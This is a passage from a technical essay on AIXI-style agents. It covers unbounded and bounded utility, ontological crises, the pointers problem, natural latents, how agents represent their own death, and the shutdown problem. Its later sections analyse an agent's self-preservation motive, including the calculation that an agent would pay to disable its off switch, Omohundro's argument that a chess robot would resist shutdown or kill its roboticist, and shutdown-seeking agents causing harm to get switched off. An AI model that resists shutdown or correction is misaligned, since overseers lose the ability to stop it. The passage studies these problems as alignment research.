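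In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that this happens under a much wider class of priors. His agent faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers and has tried finitely many inputs. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results. The prior only has to stay above some positive computable lower bound, so the prior can shrink far faster than $1/k^2$.

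The proof uses a sequence $B(n)$, the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs gives on one particular untried input. For any computable function $f$, $B(n)$ exceeds $f(n)$ infinitely often. De Blanc builds hypotheses that reproduce all the data so far and whose output on the untried input has a utility of at least $B(n)$. Their probabilities can't shrink fast enough to compensate, because the prior has a computable lower bound. Infinitely many terms of the expected-utility sum therefore have a size of at least 1, and a series converges only if its terms shrink to zero. So a computable utility function has convergent expected values if and only if it is bounded. More evidence doesn't solve the problem, since the same construction works for any finite amount of data.

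*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a later theorem about agents that, like AIXI, exchange actions and percepts with an environment. The utility function scores the whole infinite sequence of percepts. It is computably unbounded from above if a program can take any number and find a finite string of percepts that guarantees a higher utility. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is always undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

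De Blanc considers four ways out:

- A utility function that depends on something other than percepts would fall outside the theorem, though he thinks the argument may extend to some of these functions. It does extend to the agent that counts people.
- An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expected values. His example sets the utility of a percept sequence equal to its complexity, so that the most valuable sequences are also the least probable. It is hard to see who would want an agent with this goal.
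- A smaller hypothesis space might leave out the troublesome worlds, but this is the opposite of what Bensinger proposed.
- A bounded utility function guarantees convergence.

The LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* disputes the 2007 result and questions whether any agent could have an unbounded utility function, given that the universe is finite. But expected utility is a sum over every world the agent considers possible, and a Solomonoff-style prior includes computable worlds of every size. A finite universe would help only if the designer also assigned zero probability to every world above some size.

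### What bounded utility gives up

If no world can score more than $M$, no expected utility can exceed $M$, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. This bound has a drawback when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent scores saving $N$ lives as $N/(N + 1{,}000{,}000)$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving a billion lives scores about 0.9990, and saving a trillion scores about 0.999999. This agent prefers saving a billion people for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion, although the gamble saves 999 times as many people on average.

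If the designer replaces the million in the formula with a trillion, the gamble scores about 0.5 and the certain billion only about 0.001, so the agent gambles. The designer has to choose this constant, and no evidence about the world can settle it.

A bound can also be so high that unlikely, extreme outcomes still decide what the agent does. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests replacing an infinite punishment for falling off a cliff with a very large but bounded one. Rob estimates that it might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect, and he worries that avoiding it might dominate AIXI's actions. With 1,000 cycles left and a reward of up to 1 in each, the punishment would be about 1,000. A 2% risk of it would then mean an expected loss of about 20, which outweighs a mountain rescue worth 15 units of reward. The expected utilities exist, but the agent's choice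 depends heavily on how it estimates a small probability.

Bounded rewards don't guarantee that a best policy exists. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward only once, by taking a particular action. The reward at step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$, and the agent does not discount the future. Acting at step 2 gives a reward of 0.5, and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the available reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

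Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that the first $n$ steps of a history must determine its utility more and more closely as $n$ grows. With finitely many possible actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is also bounded. But continuity excludes some goals people might want to give an agent. For example, the agent can't put a fixed value on humanity surviving forever, because no finite stretch of history can establish that it will. The agent can still value each further century of survival if later centuries count for less and less.

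### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) opens with the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers specify the temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what its world consists of.

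Each program in a Solomonoff-style hypothesis space can have its own kind of internal states, so the difficulty arises for every hypothesis the agent takes seriously. De Blanc suggests that programmers write a utility function for one model they understand, then use a fixed procedure to translate it to all the others before they switch the agent on.

His procedure works on models with finitely many hidden states. It looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average of old utilities:

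$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

A second map, $\psi$, goes from the old model to the new one. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. De Blanc looks for the pair that makes such predictions as accurate as possible. Let $T^x$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $x$, let $A$ be the matrix of probabilities for sensor readings, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. The quantity to minimize is

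$$\sum_x \Bigl[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\Bigr] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when two distributions match and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc runs a simple search ten times from random starting maps. The table shows the results of applying the best map he finds to the goal he gave the agent and to a different goal, standing in the third of the old cells.

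| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved, partly because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The other goal becomes ambiguous. Old cell 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, but in the longer corridor these are two different cells. The map assigns full utility to cell 4 and about half to cell 3, although the old utility function does not specify which cell the designer meant.

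The choice of map is also partly arbitrary. De Blanc's search found several local optima, and he kept the one with the best score. Because the corridor is symmetrical, the mirror image of his map has the same score but swaps the 50.3% and the 49.6%. If the goal is old cell 3, new cell 3 is worth 0.496 under his map and 0.503 under the mirror image. An agent choosing between that cell and a gamble worth 0.5 would therefore decide differently under the two maps.

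In the hospital, an arbitrary choice of map could reverse the goal. Suppose the old model has one state in which the patient is alive and another in which the patient is dead but the monitor shows a pulse. Also suppose the two states behave identically under every action. De Blanc's criterion depends only on how states behave, not on their labels, so a map that swaps the two states scores as well as the correct map. The swapped map would make the agent prefer the dead patient. A richer model could break the tie by including other differences between living and dead patients.

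De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is computationally intractable for large models. He offers it as a starting point for work on the problem.

A designer could also avoid translating goals afterwards by fixing a coarse model in advance and admitting only hypotheses that come with a map to it. The coarse model of the corridor might have three states: the left end, the right end and everything in between. Corridors of four, five or 500 cells all fit it, and "stand at the right end" has a meaning in each, so adding hypotheses can't leave the goal undefined. But the coarse model has to be general enough to fit the real world, because the hypothesis space excludes any world that doesn't fit.

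### Values that depend on things nobody observes

This problem also arises when a machine has to serve people whose model of the world differs from its own, even if the machine's model never changes. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people mostly value latent variables, which are things in their models of the world that they infer but don't observe directly. They care about trees and other people, not the light that reaches their eyes. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out.

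Some latent variables don't correspond to anything real. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts. Convincing the person that the ghosts are happy would miss the point, because the person wants the ghosts to actually be happy. But the AI could do nothing else to satisfy the wish.

A program can predict well without containing the variables that people value. A model of every molecule in a forest may have no variable for "tree", and a stored table of sensor readings has none for "job done". Wentworth describes the resulting dilemma: an AI that uses the human's model may predict wrongly, but if it uses a better model of its own, the inputs to the human's values may be undefined.

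Asking people doesn't solve this problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds in which they see mass graves on the news, so the AI learns to prefer mass killings that stay out of the news. The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but then they would have to predict the consequences. Their models of the world may not be able to represent the action at all, just as a premodern person's model could not represent genetic engineering. Observing people's behavior isn't enough either. A person may care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices give no evidence of how much they care.

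A larger hypothesis space doesn't make this easier, because neither Solomonoff's prior nor the evidence favors programs with a variable for what people value.

### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth thinks that some latent variables do correspond to something in the world. For example, "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about others. A later paper, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), proves conditions under which such a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one model to another.

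The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may explain these parts with different latent variables, but once the value of either agent's variable is known, $X_1$ must give no further information about $X_2$. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses.

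She can be sure of this if and only if her variable can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The condition is necessary because Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each. It is sufficient because Bob's variable must capture all the information the two parts share. Anything Alice can work out from each part alone is shared information, so Bob's variable determines it.

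Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of a distant one. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep a goal about temperature when it moves to quantum physics, as long as the new model makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains how they are connected. This is not guaranteed for a goal about individual atoms.

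The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the recorded side. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

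But many things that people value may not be natural latents. A stranger's happiness, for example, may leave no trace in two separate parts of the world that both agents can predict. Where a natural latent exists, the theorem proves a translation is possible, but the agents still have to find it. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of predictions, whereas an agent can change the world it predicts. A patient's pulse, breathing and skin temperature normally all indicate whether the patient is alive. If a robot tampers with a sensor that measures one of these, the readings stop agreeing, and "alive" may no longer be a natural latent of them.

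Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) is another attempt to explain which latent variables a model should have. According to the post *elementary condensation*, its main claim is roughly that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. The review *Condensation* describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's. Neither theory specifies a utility function. If they are right, it is more plausible that an AI's model will contain some of the concepts a designer wants to refer to.

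### What counts as a robust preference

An agent's preferences are robust if its rankings stay the same when hypotheses are added, reweighted or redescribed. Its ranking of scenarios can be fully robust, because if each world has a fixed utility, adding or reweighting other worlds doesn't change how any two compare. Its ranking of actions can't be, because an agent learns by reweighting its hypotheses, and evidence would be useless to it if this never changed its choices. For actions, it makes more sense to ask how much the hypotheses can change before the ranking does.

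Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and $M$, and action $a$ beats action $b$ by an expected utility of $\Delta$. New hypotheses then take up a share $\varepsilon$ of the agent's belief, while the old ones keep their relative weights. At worst, $b$ beats $a$ by $M$ in every new hypothesis. The ranking is certain to survive if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta > \varepsilon M$$

With $\Delta = 0.05$ and $M = 1$, the new hypotheses can take up to about 4.8% of the agent's belief without changing its choice. With $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, the limit falls to about one part in 20 million. If utility is unbounded, no limit guarantees that the choice stays the same. A bound on utility therefore makes preferences robust in practice only if it isn't too large compared with the differences that matter in ordinary decisions.

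A designer can reweight hypotheses just by choosing a different programming language to measure their length. This matters little for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that, on a deterministic computable sequence, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. It can matter more for a choice between actions. In the earlier example of AIXI's two buttons, the right button beat the left by 160 to 128 because of a large reward in an 8-bit environment. If that environment took 9 bits to describe, its weight would halve and the right button would score only 80, so AIXI would choose the left button instead. A ranking holds under every reweighting only if the preferred action is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

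Of these tests, AIXI passes redescription most easily. Its utility depends on percepts, so it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis describes the world in terms of atoms or quantum fields. (Adding a constant to every reward can flip AIXI's rankings once worlds can end, even though it may look like a mere redescription.) An agent that cares about patients or trees passes only if it has a reliable way to find them in every hypothesis. Bensinger's agent would therefore have wider preferences than AIXI but, in this respect, less robust ones, unless its designer also solved this translation problem.

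## Can the agent represent its own death, and what does it then prefer?

The smallest addition to AIXI's hypothesis space would be a world that ends. AIXI adds up rewards over a lifetime whose length its designer sets in advance, but an accident may destroy the machine sooner. An agent has no reason to avoid this outcome if it can't represent it. If it can, it needs a value for a history that ends early, and that value depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, which ordinary decision theory treats as arbitrary.

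### The anvil problem

Suppose a laboratory builds AIXI, connects it to a camera and a robot arm, and leaves an anvil within reach. AIXI considers dropping the anvil on its own processor. If all its hypotheses produce percepts forever, it can only compare possible next percepts, some of which may look rewarding. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob guesses that an AIXI that has spent its life in a lab would probably expect to go on seeing the lab. If it had noticed grit on the camera lens, it might expect a clearer view with the camera out of the way. The anvil problem is that AIXI might destroy itself in an experiment because it can't represent the result.

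Xia first suggests that AIXI's limited lifetime already works like mortality, since AIXI doesn't care about anything after the final cycle. Rob answers that the programmer chooses the final cycle in advance, and a disaster can come earlier. Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis in which high rewards continue after a sign of imminent death. The programmer would need a list of all the camera images that might precede a death, and AIXI's design offers no way to write one. A third idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Rob thinks that if this fear were strong enough to stop AIXI from testing it, AIXI would also fear harmless situations. If the fear were weaker, he thinks AIXI would test it and lose it.

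Xia's last proposal widens the hypothesis space by letting programs print 2, which stands for DEATH, as well as 0 and 1. The designer would remove every program that prints anything else after its first 2. Without this rule, AIXI would treat DEATH as one more symbol and go on predicting 0s and 1s after it. Alternatively, the designer could admit programs that halt. Xia points out that both changes are easy to define.

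### Does a program that ends have to be longer?

Rob replies that AIXI would consider such programs too unlikely. He argues that for any program that reproduces AIXI's past and then prints DEATH forever, a shorter program reproduces that past and then continues the same pattern. An agent that has seen only 0s and 1s would therefore never strongly expect a 2.

But a longer program still has some weight, and AIXI would lose a lot of reward by dying. Suppose the shortest program in which the anvil ends AIXI's percepts is 10 bits longer than the shortest one in which it changes nothing. AIXI then gives death a probability of 1 in 1,025. If it earns 0.6 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left, it would lose 600 by dying, so dropping the anvil has an expected loss of about 0.59. This is only about one cycle's reward, but it is enough to stop AIXI from dropping the anvil if it gains nothing by doing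 so.

Suppose a third program is as long as the one with death in it, but gives the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle after the anvil falls. AIXI would gain 400 in that world, which is less than the 600 it could lose, so it still leaves the anvil alone. If leaving the anvil alone gave it only 0.4 per cycle, it could gain 600 and lose 400, so it would drop the anvil. Death is in the hypothesis space in both cases, but AIXI has no reason to consider it more likely than maximum reward, and Rob is right that adding halting programs doesn't give it a reason to.

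His claim about length is less certain. In a programming language where a program stops printing once it runs out of instructions, a program needs a loop to continue but no extra bits to stop. The claim is most plausible when a short law explains the agent's past, because making an exception to the law takes extra bits.

Xia also offers a counterexample. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff-style predictor should give a high probability to 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, an endless null output. Rob objects that for a Cartesian agent, the end of a sequence is more like seeing the word "pineapple" after a long series of numbers than like a drop to zero. Xia answers that the zeros are enough. Rob then replies that AIXI's memories will be a complicated mixture in which every run of 0s has eventually given way to a 1, so the simplest explanation is unlikely to predict zeros forever after a jump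 from a cliff.

### Silence as death

Hutter's AIXI doesn't need Xia's changes to its hypothesis space. Its hypotheses are semimeasures, so programs that print for a while and then fall silent are already among them. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret that silence as the agent's death. For a history $h$ followed by an action $a$, they define the chance of death in environment $\mu$ as

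$$L_\mu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)$$

where $e$ runs over the percepts that might come next. This is the semimeasure loss as a share of the probability still left. In the earlier example of the 12-bit program that falls silent, it is 1/17. Martin and colleagues call this death because an agent is a rule for choosing actions from histories that end in a percept. If no percept arrives, the agent can never act again.

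Their second definition resembles Xia's DEATH symbol. The agent enters a death-state if it receives a special "death percept" and will keep receiving it forever, whatever it does. To compare the two definitions, Martin and colleagues convert any environment $\mu$ into an environment $\mu'$ that always produces a percept. Where $\mu$'s probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1, $\mu'$ assigns the missing probability to the death percept, which carries a reward of 0. All other percepts keep their probabilities.

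Every policy has the same value in both environments. The expected reward in $\mu'$ is a sum over histories. Histories without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards as in $\mu$, and the death percept adds only zero rewards. An agent that maximizes reward therefore behaves identically in $\mu$ and $\mu'$.

This supports Xia's claims that halting and a DEATH symbol serve the same purpose and that zeros are enough. It also means that including worlds that end doesn't widen the range of preferences of an agent that only adds up rewards. Such an agent ranks a history that ends after a total reward of 5 equally with one that continues from there with zeros, and AIXI could already rank the second kind.

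The equivalence depends on how the agent counts rewards. Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI includes only programs that print percepts all the way to the final cycle. If a program gave a reward of 0.6 in each of 999 cycles and then stopped printing before the final cycle, none of those rewards would count. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) identifies the same problem for infinite lifetimes, where this definition of value assumes that the agent survives forever. A recursive definition, which Martin and colleagues use, solves the problem by counting each reward when it arrives.

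### Why subtracting 1 can make an agent choose death

Suppose a safe action earns a reward of 0.6 and a lethal one ends the agent's percepts at once. The lethal action is worth 0, so the agent chooses the safe one. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the safe action earns −0.4. The lethal action is still worth 0 because no reward follows it, so the agent now chooses to die.

In ordinary decision theory, this subtraction makes no difference. If every option leads to the same number of rewards, adding a constant $c$ to each reward changes all the totals equally. Once worlds can end, the totals change by different amounts:

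$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi) = V_{\text{old}}(\pi) + c\,T(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $T(\pi)$ is the expected number of cycles in which the agent receives a percept. In the example, $c$ is −1, and $T$ is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the lethal one. A negative $c$ penalizes each further cycle of life, and a positive $c$ rewards it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still does not change the agent's preferences, because a reward of zero remains zero.

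Martin and colleagues prove two extreme cases for an agent that knows its true environment and assigns death a value of 0. If no reward is negative, as on a scale from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids actions that lead to certain immediate death as long as some other action has a non-zero value. If all rewards are negative, as when they lie between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

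The designer can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death-state and shifting its reward along with the others. The agent would then compare −0.4 with −1 and choose to live. But this requires the designer to decide how bad death is. With semimeasures alone, the designer makes that decision implicitly by choosing where zero falls on the reward scale.

### What an agent learns from surviving

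An agent can't learn from its own death, because it receives no percept to update on. Martin and colleagues compare a risky world $\mu$ with a safe twin, which scales up $\mu$'s predictions at every step so that they add up to 1. Each time the agent survives, the ratio of its belief in the risky world to its belief in the safe twin falls or stays the same.

Suppose a mountain rescue robot gives equal probability to two worlds. In one, each rescue has a 1% chance of destroying it, and in the other, rescues are safe. The probability of surviving 100 rescues is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, in the risky world and 1 in the safe world. If the robot survives 100 rescues, its belief in the risky world therefore falls to about 27%. After 500, it is below 1%. But if the robot is in the risky world, the next rescue still has a 1% chance of destroying it.

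The robot is reasoning correctly, although Martin and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. If 1,000 such robots start in each world, 100 rescues leave all 1,000 surviving in the safe world and about 366 in the risky one. About 27% of the survivors are in the risky world, and each survivor assigns that probability to being there. Those in the risky world are overconfident, but they have no evidence of it.

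Martin and colleagues prove a stronger result for AIXI. If the true world is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero over the actions it actually takes, even when the true chance doesn't. The proof shows that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin have a finite sum. But an agent facing a constant 1% risk of death will almost certainly die eventually, so the limit describes a history that almost never happens. In practice, the agent's gradually rising confidence that it will survive matters more than the limit.

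These results don't extend to actions the agent avoids. If AIXI never jumps off a cliff, a world where jumping kills it and a world where jumping is harmless would give it the same experiences, so it may keep believing the jump would be fatal. The same is true of an anvil it never lifts, so any caution has to come from its initial weights.

A machine might instead learn about death from what happens to others. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* asked whether two identical machines could come to recognize each other. Another replied that this wouldn't teach a machine about death, because its own percepts would continue after it saw its twin destroyed. A later comment proposed a stronger version, in which several machines share their streams of percepts and someone drops an anvil on one of them. The others would receive garbage from the broken machine and might conclude that an anvil would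 do the same to them. The equivalence between death and a zero-reward state supports this version, because a machine doesn't need to understand death if it can predict that its own rewards would stop. It still needs a reason to expect that an anvil would affect it the same way.

### Giving an ended history its own utility

An agent that adds up rewards can't distinguish an early death from a life that continues without reward. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter remove this limit with a utility function that scores every history, finite or infinite. They prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The semimeasure loss at a given point is the probability that the history ends there. Expected utility is then an ordinary probability-weighted average over these histories.

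The designer of a hospital robot could assign a utility of 0.9 to a history that ends after the robot has handed over its patients, and 0.1 to one that ends in the middle of an operation. Neither has to score the same as a history that continues with no reward. This broadens the agent's range of preferences, and it requires both hypotheses in which percepts end and a utility function that scores those endings separately.

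Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which also limits how the designer can treat death. A fixed penalty of 10 for dying at any time would violate continuity, because the longer a history that ends in death matches an endless one, the closer their utilities must be. The penalty therefore has to shrink toward zero as death comes later.

The agent's utility function also still depends only on its history. Suppose the robot can shield a patient from a falling beam but would be crushed doing so. Its percepts end at the same moment whether or not the patient survives, so the utility function gives both outcomes the same score. One comment on *The Problem with AIXI* objects that a halting program predicts the end of everything rather than a world that continues without AIXI. Another replies that programs can model an entire universe, including states without the agent.

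Both comments describe possible programs. One program may stop running, while another stops printing but keeps computing what happens to the patient. AIXI can't tell them apart because they produce the same percepts. A utility function that depends on the program itself, like Mennen's, could score the second program by the patient's later health, but his formula would first have to include programs that stop printing before the final cycle. The robot could then prefer a world in which it is gone and the patient lives.

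### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter also consider a reading in which the agent doesn't die. The percepts continue, but some hypotheses no longer predict them, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The semimeasure $\nu$ then represents a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it.

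Suppose an action leads to a utility of 3 with probability 0.5 and a utility of 1 with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is missing, and no other utilities are possible. An ordinary average can't handle the missing part without a decision about where it belongs. The Choquet integral, a generalization of expected value, avoids this problem by asking how likely the utility is to reach each level $b$. For utilities that are never negative, it is

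$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db$$

The calculation has two parts:

1. For levels from 0 to 1, every possible continuation qualifies, including the unknown ones, so the probability is 1. This part contributes 1 × 1 = 1.
2. For levels from 1 to 3, only the outcome worth 3 is known to qualify, so the probability is 0.5. This part contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The total is 2. Giving the missing 0.2 to the worst possible utility produces the same number: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this holds in general, because the Choquet integral of a bounded utility is the lowest expected utility in the credal set.

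The choice of reading can determine what the agent does. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", a safe action earns 1 each time. A risky action earns 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The agent gives the first reward a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. The value of always choosing the risky one depends on the missing probability:

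| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, with the worst case assumed | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Left out, with the other probabilities scaled up | 1 | 2 | Risky |

The worst case in the second row is fairly mild because the lowest possible reward in this environment is 1. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the worst continuation would give zero reward. The Choquet integral would then equal AIXI's usual value, and the agent would behave the same whether its designer interpreted the missing probability as death or ignorance.

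Under the ignorance reading, subtracting 1 from every reward also no longer reverses the agent's preference. Every member of the credal set is an ordinary probability distribution, so shifting the rewards changes all the expected values equally. In the example with rewards of 0.6 and 0, the lethal action gets the value of the worst possible continuation, which is 0 when rewards range from 0 to 1 and −1 when they range from −1 to 0. The agent therefore chooses to live in both cases.

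An agent that always assumes the worst continuation has a narrower range of preferences, because it can never rate an ending above the worst life that might have followed. Unlike utilities under the death reading, it can't represent a patient's wish to die rather than suffer, or a robot's preference for shutdown over years of doing harm. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that someone might still find a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

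The ignorance reading has an advantage in computability. If a program can approximate a non-negative, continuous utility function from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. It can do the same for the value of the best policy, by evaluating all policies in parallel and tracking the highest value found. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative, because the estimate goes down as the program discovers more of the probability of a bad history. Even under the ignorance reading, though, a lower bound on each action's value doesn't determine which of two actions is better. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result doesn't directly improve on the existing method for approximating AIXI, which only needs estimates that eventually converge.

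### The anvil and the off switch

Rob considers it an advantage that a non-Cartesian agent would learn to fear death. He argues that, given reasonable beliefs and almost any goal, it would see that it has to survive to achieve that goal. He takes this argument from Omohundro (2008), who presented it as a warning. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off and will copy itself onto other machines. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a motive to kill the roboticist, because its chess utility function gives murder no negative weight.

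The same calculation that gives the agent a reason to avoid the anvil also gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose AIXI earns 0.6 units of reward per cycle, has 1,000 cycles left, and sees a 5% chance that someone will switch it off now. It would lose 600 units if it were shut down, so it would give up as much as 0.05 × 600 = 30 units to disable the switch. It would give up the same amount to remove an anvil that had a 5% chance of falling on it.

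A designer might therefore want to leave death out of the hypothesis space. An agent that didn't know a switch could stop its rewards would have no reason to disable the switch, but it would also have no reason to avoid the anvil. And it might not stay ignorant. AIXI can learn from ordinary percepts that its rewards drop to zero when people reach for a switch, and by Martin and colleagues' equivalence, a permanent reward of zero motivates it as strongly as death.

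A utility over the state of the world can weaken the agent's motive to resist being switched off. Suppose a hospital robot cares about its patient, who has a 90% chance of survival with the robot and 88% with a human nurse. Replacing the robot would lower that chance by only two percentage points, so it has little reason to resist. But the motive is strongest when people most need to be able to switch the robot off because it has the wrong goal, since they would then probably stop pursuing that goal and the robot would lose most of what it values.

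In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask whether a utility function can make an agent accept shutdown without seeking it. Their agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It pursues its normal goal if nobody presses the button and receives a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that the agent will give something up to prevent the press if this utility is too low, and to cause the press if it is too high. The following table illustrates this with made-up numbers.

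| First action | Utility if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 2 | If worth 10 | If worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 6.0 | **10.0** | 15.0 |
| Prevent the press | 9 | 10% | **8.3** | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke the press | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 9.9 | **18.9** |

The agent works normally when shutdown is worth 10, which is also the most it can achieve if the button isn't pressed. This balance is fragile, because if the agent wins a lottery and can now achieve 100, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown, which is still worth only 10.

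Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction that keeps the two cases equal. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility $U_S$ plus

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\,a]$$

where $U_N$ is its normal utility and $a$ is its first action. The second term cancels what the agent expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with what it would have expected without a press. The agent will no longer pay to change the chance of a press, and it still shuts down when somebody presses the button.

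But until then, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button. The correction thus deliberately recreates a form of the immortality that Bensinger criticized in AIXI. As a result, if the agent writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button. It may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss brings it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Since the agent acts as if the button will stay unpressed, it expects 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues conclude that the shutdown problem remains unsolved.

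Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose the opposite approach, making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People would place an obstacle between the agent and its off switch, and let it shut down in exchange for useful work. For example, they could lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off instead of attacking anyone. Goldstein and Robinson mention that one way to give an agent this goal is to use negative rewards, which Martin and colleagues studied. Martin and colleagues had tentatively suggested a similar safeguard, an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough, before it can improve itself into a superintelligence.

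Shutdown is easier to specify as a goal than human flourishing, and an agent that achieves it can't go on gathering resources to make sure it has succeeded. The main objection, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that an agent that can't reach the switch itself might deliberately cause harm so that people will press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks, because people who notice an agent trying to overpower them can let it shut down. This works only if people notice in time. Goldstein and Robinson also warn that an agent with access to a bomb might decide that the best way to end itself is to destroy a large part of the population too.

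## Can the agent's hypotheses include agents like itself?

AIXI's hypothesis space also lacks worlds that contain agents like AIXI. Suppose a hospital runs two identical robots that have to work together. Each robot needs to predict the other and chooses based on its predictions. A designer can let programs stop in order to include worlds that end, but no equally simple change includes worlds like this one. The obstacle is the fact mentioned earlier, proved by the diagonal argument, that every computable predictor has a computable sequence it can't learn.

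### The diagonal argument

The proof constructs the sequence from the predictor itself. For any computable predictor $P$:

1. A program runs $P$ on the symbols so far and finds the probability that $P$ gives to a 1.
2. If this probability is one half or less, the program prints a 1. Otherwise it prints a 0. In both cases, $P$ gave the printed symbol a probability of at most 1/2.
3. The program repeats this forever. After $n$ symbols, $P$ has given the whole string $x_{1:n}$ a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.
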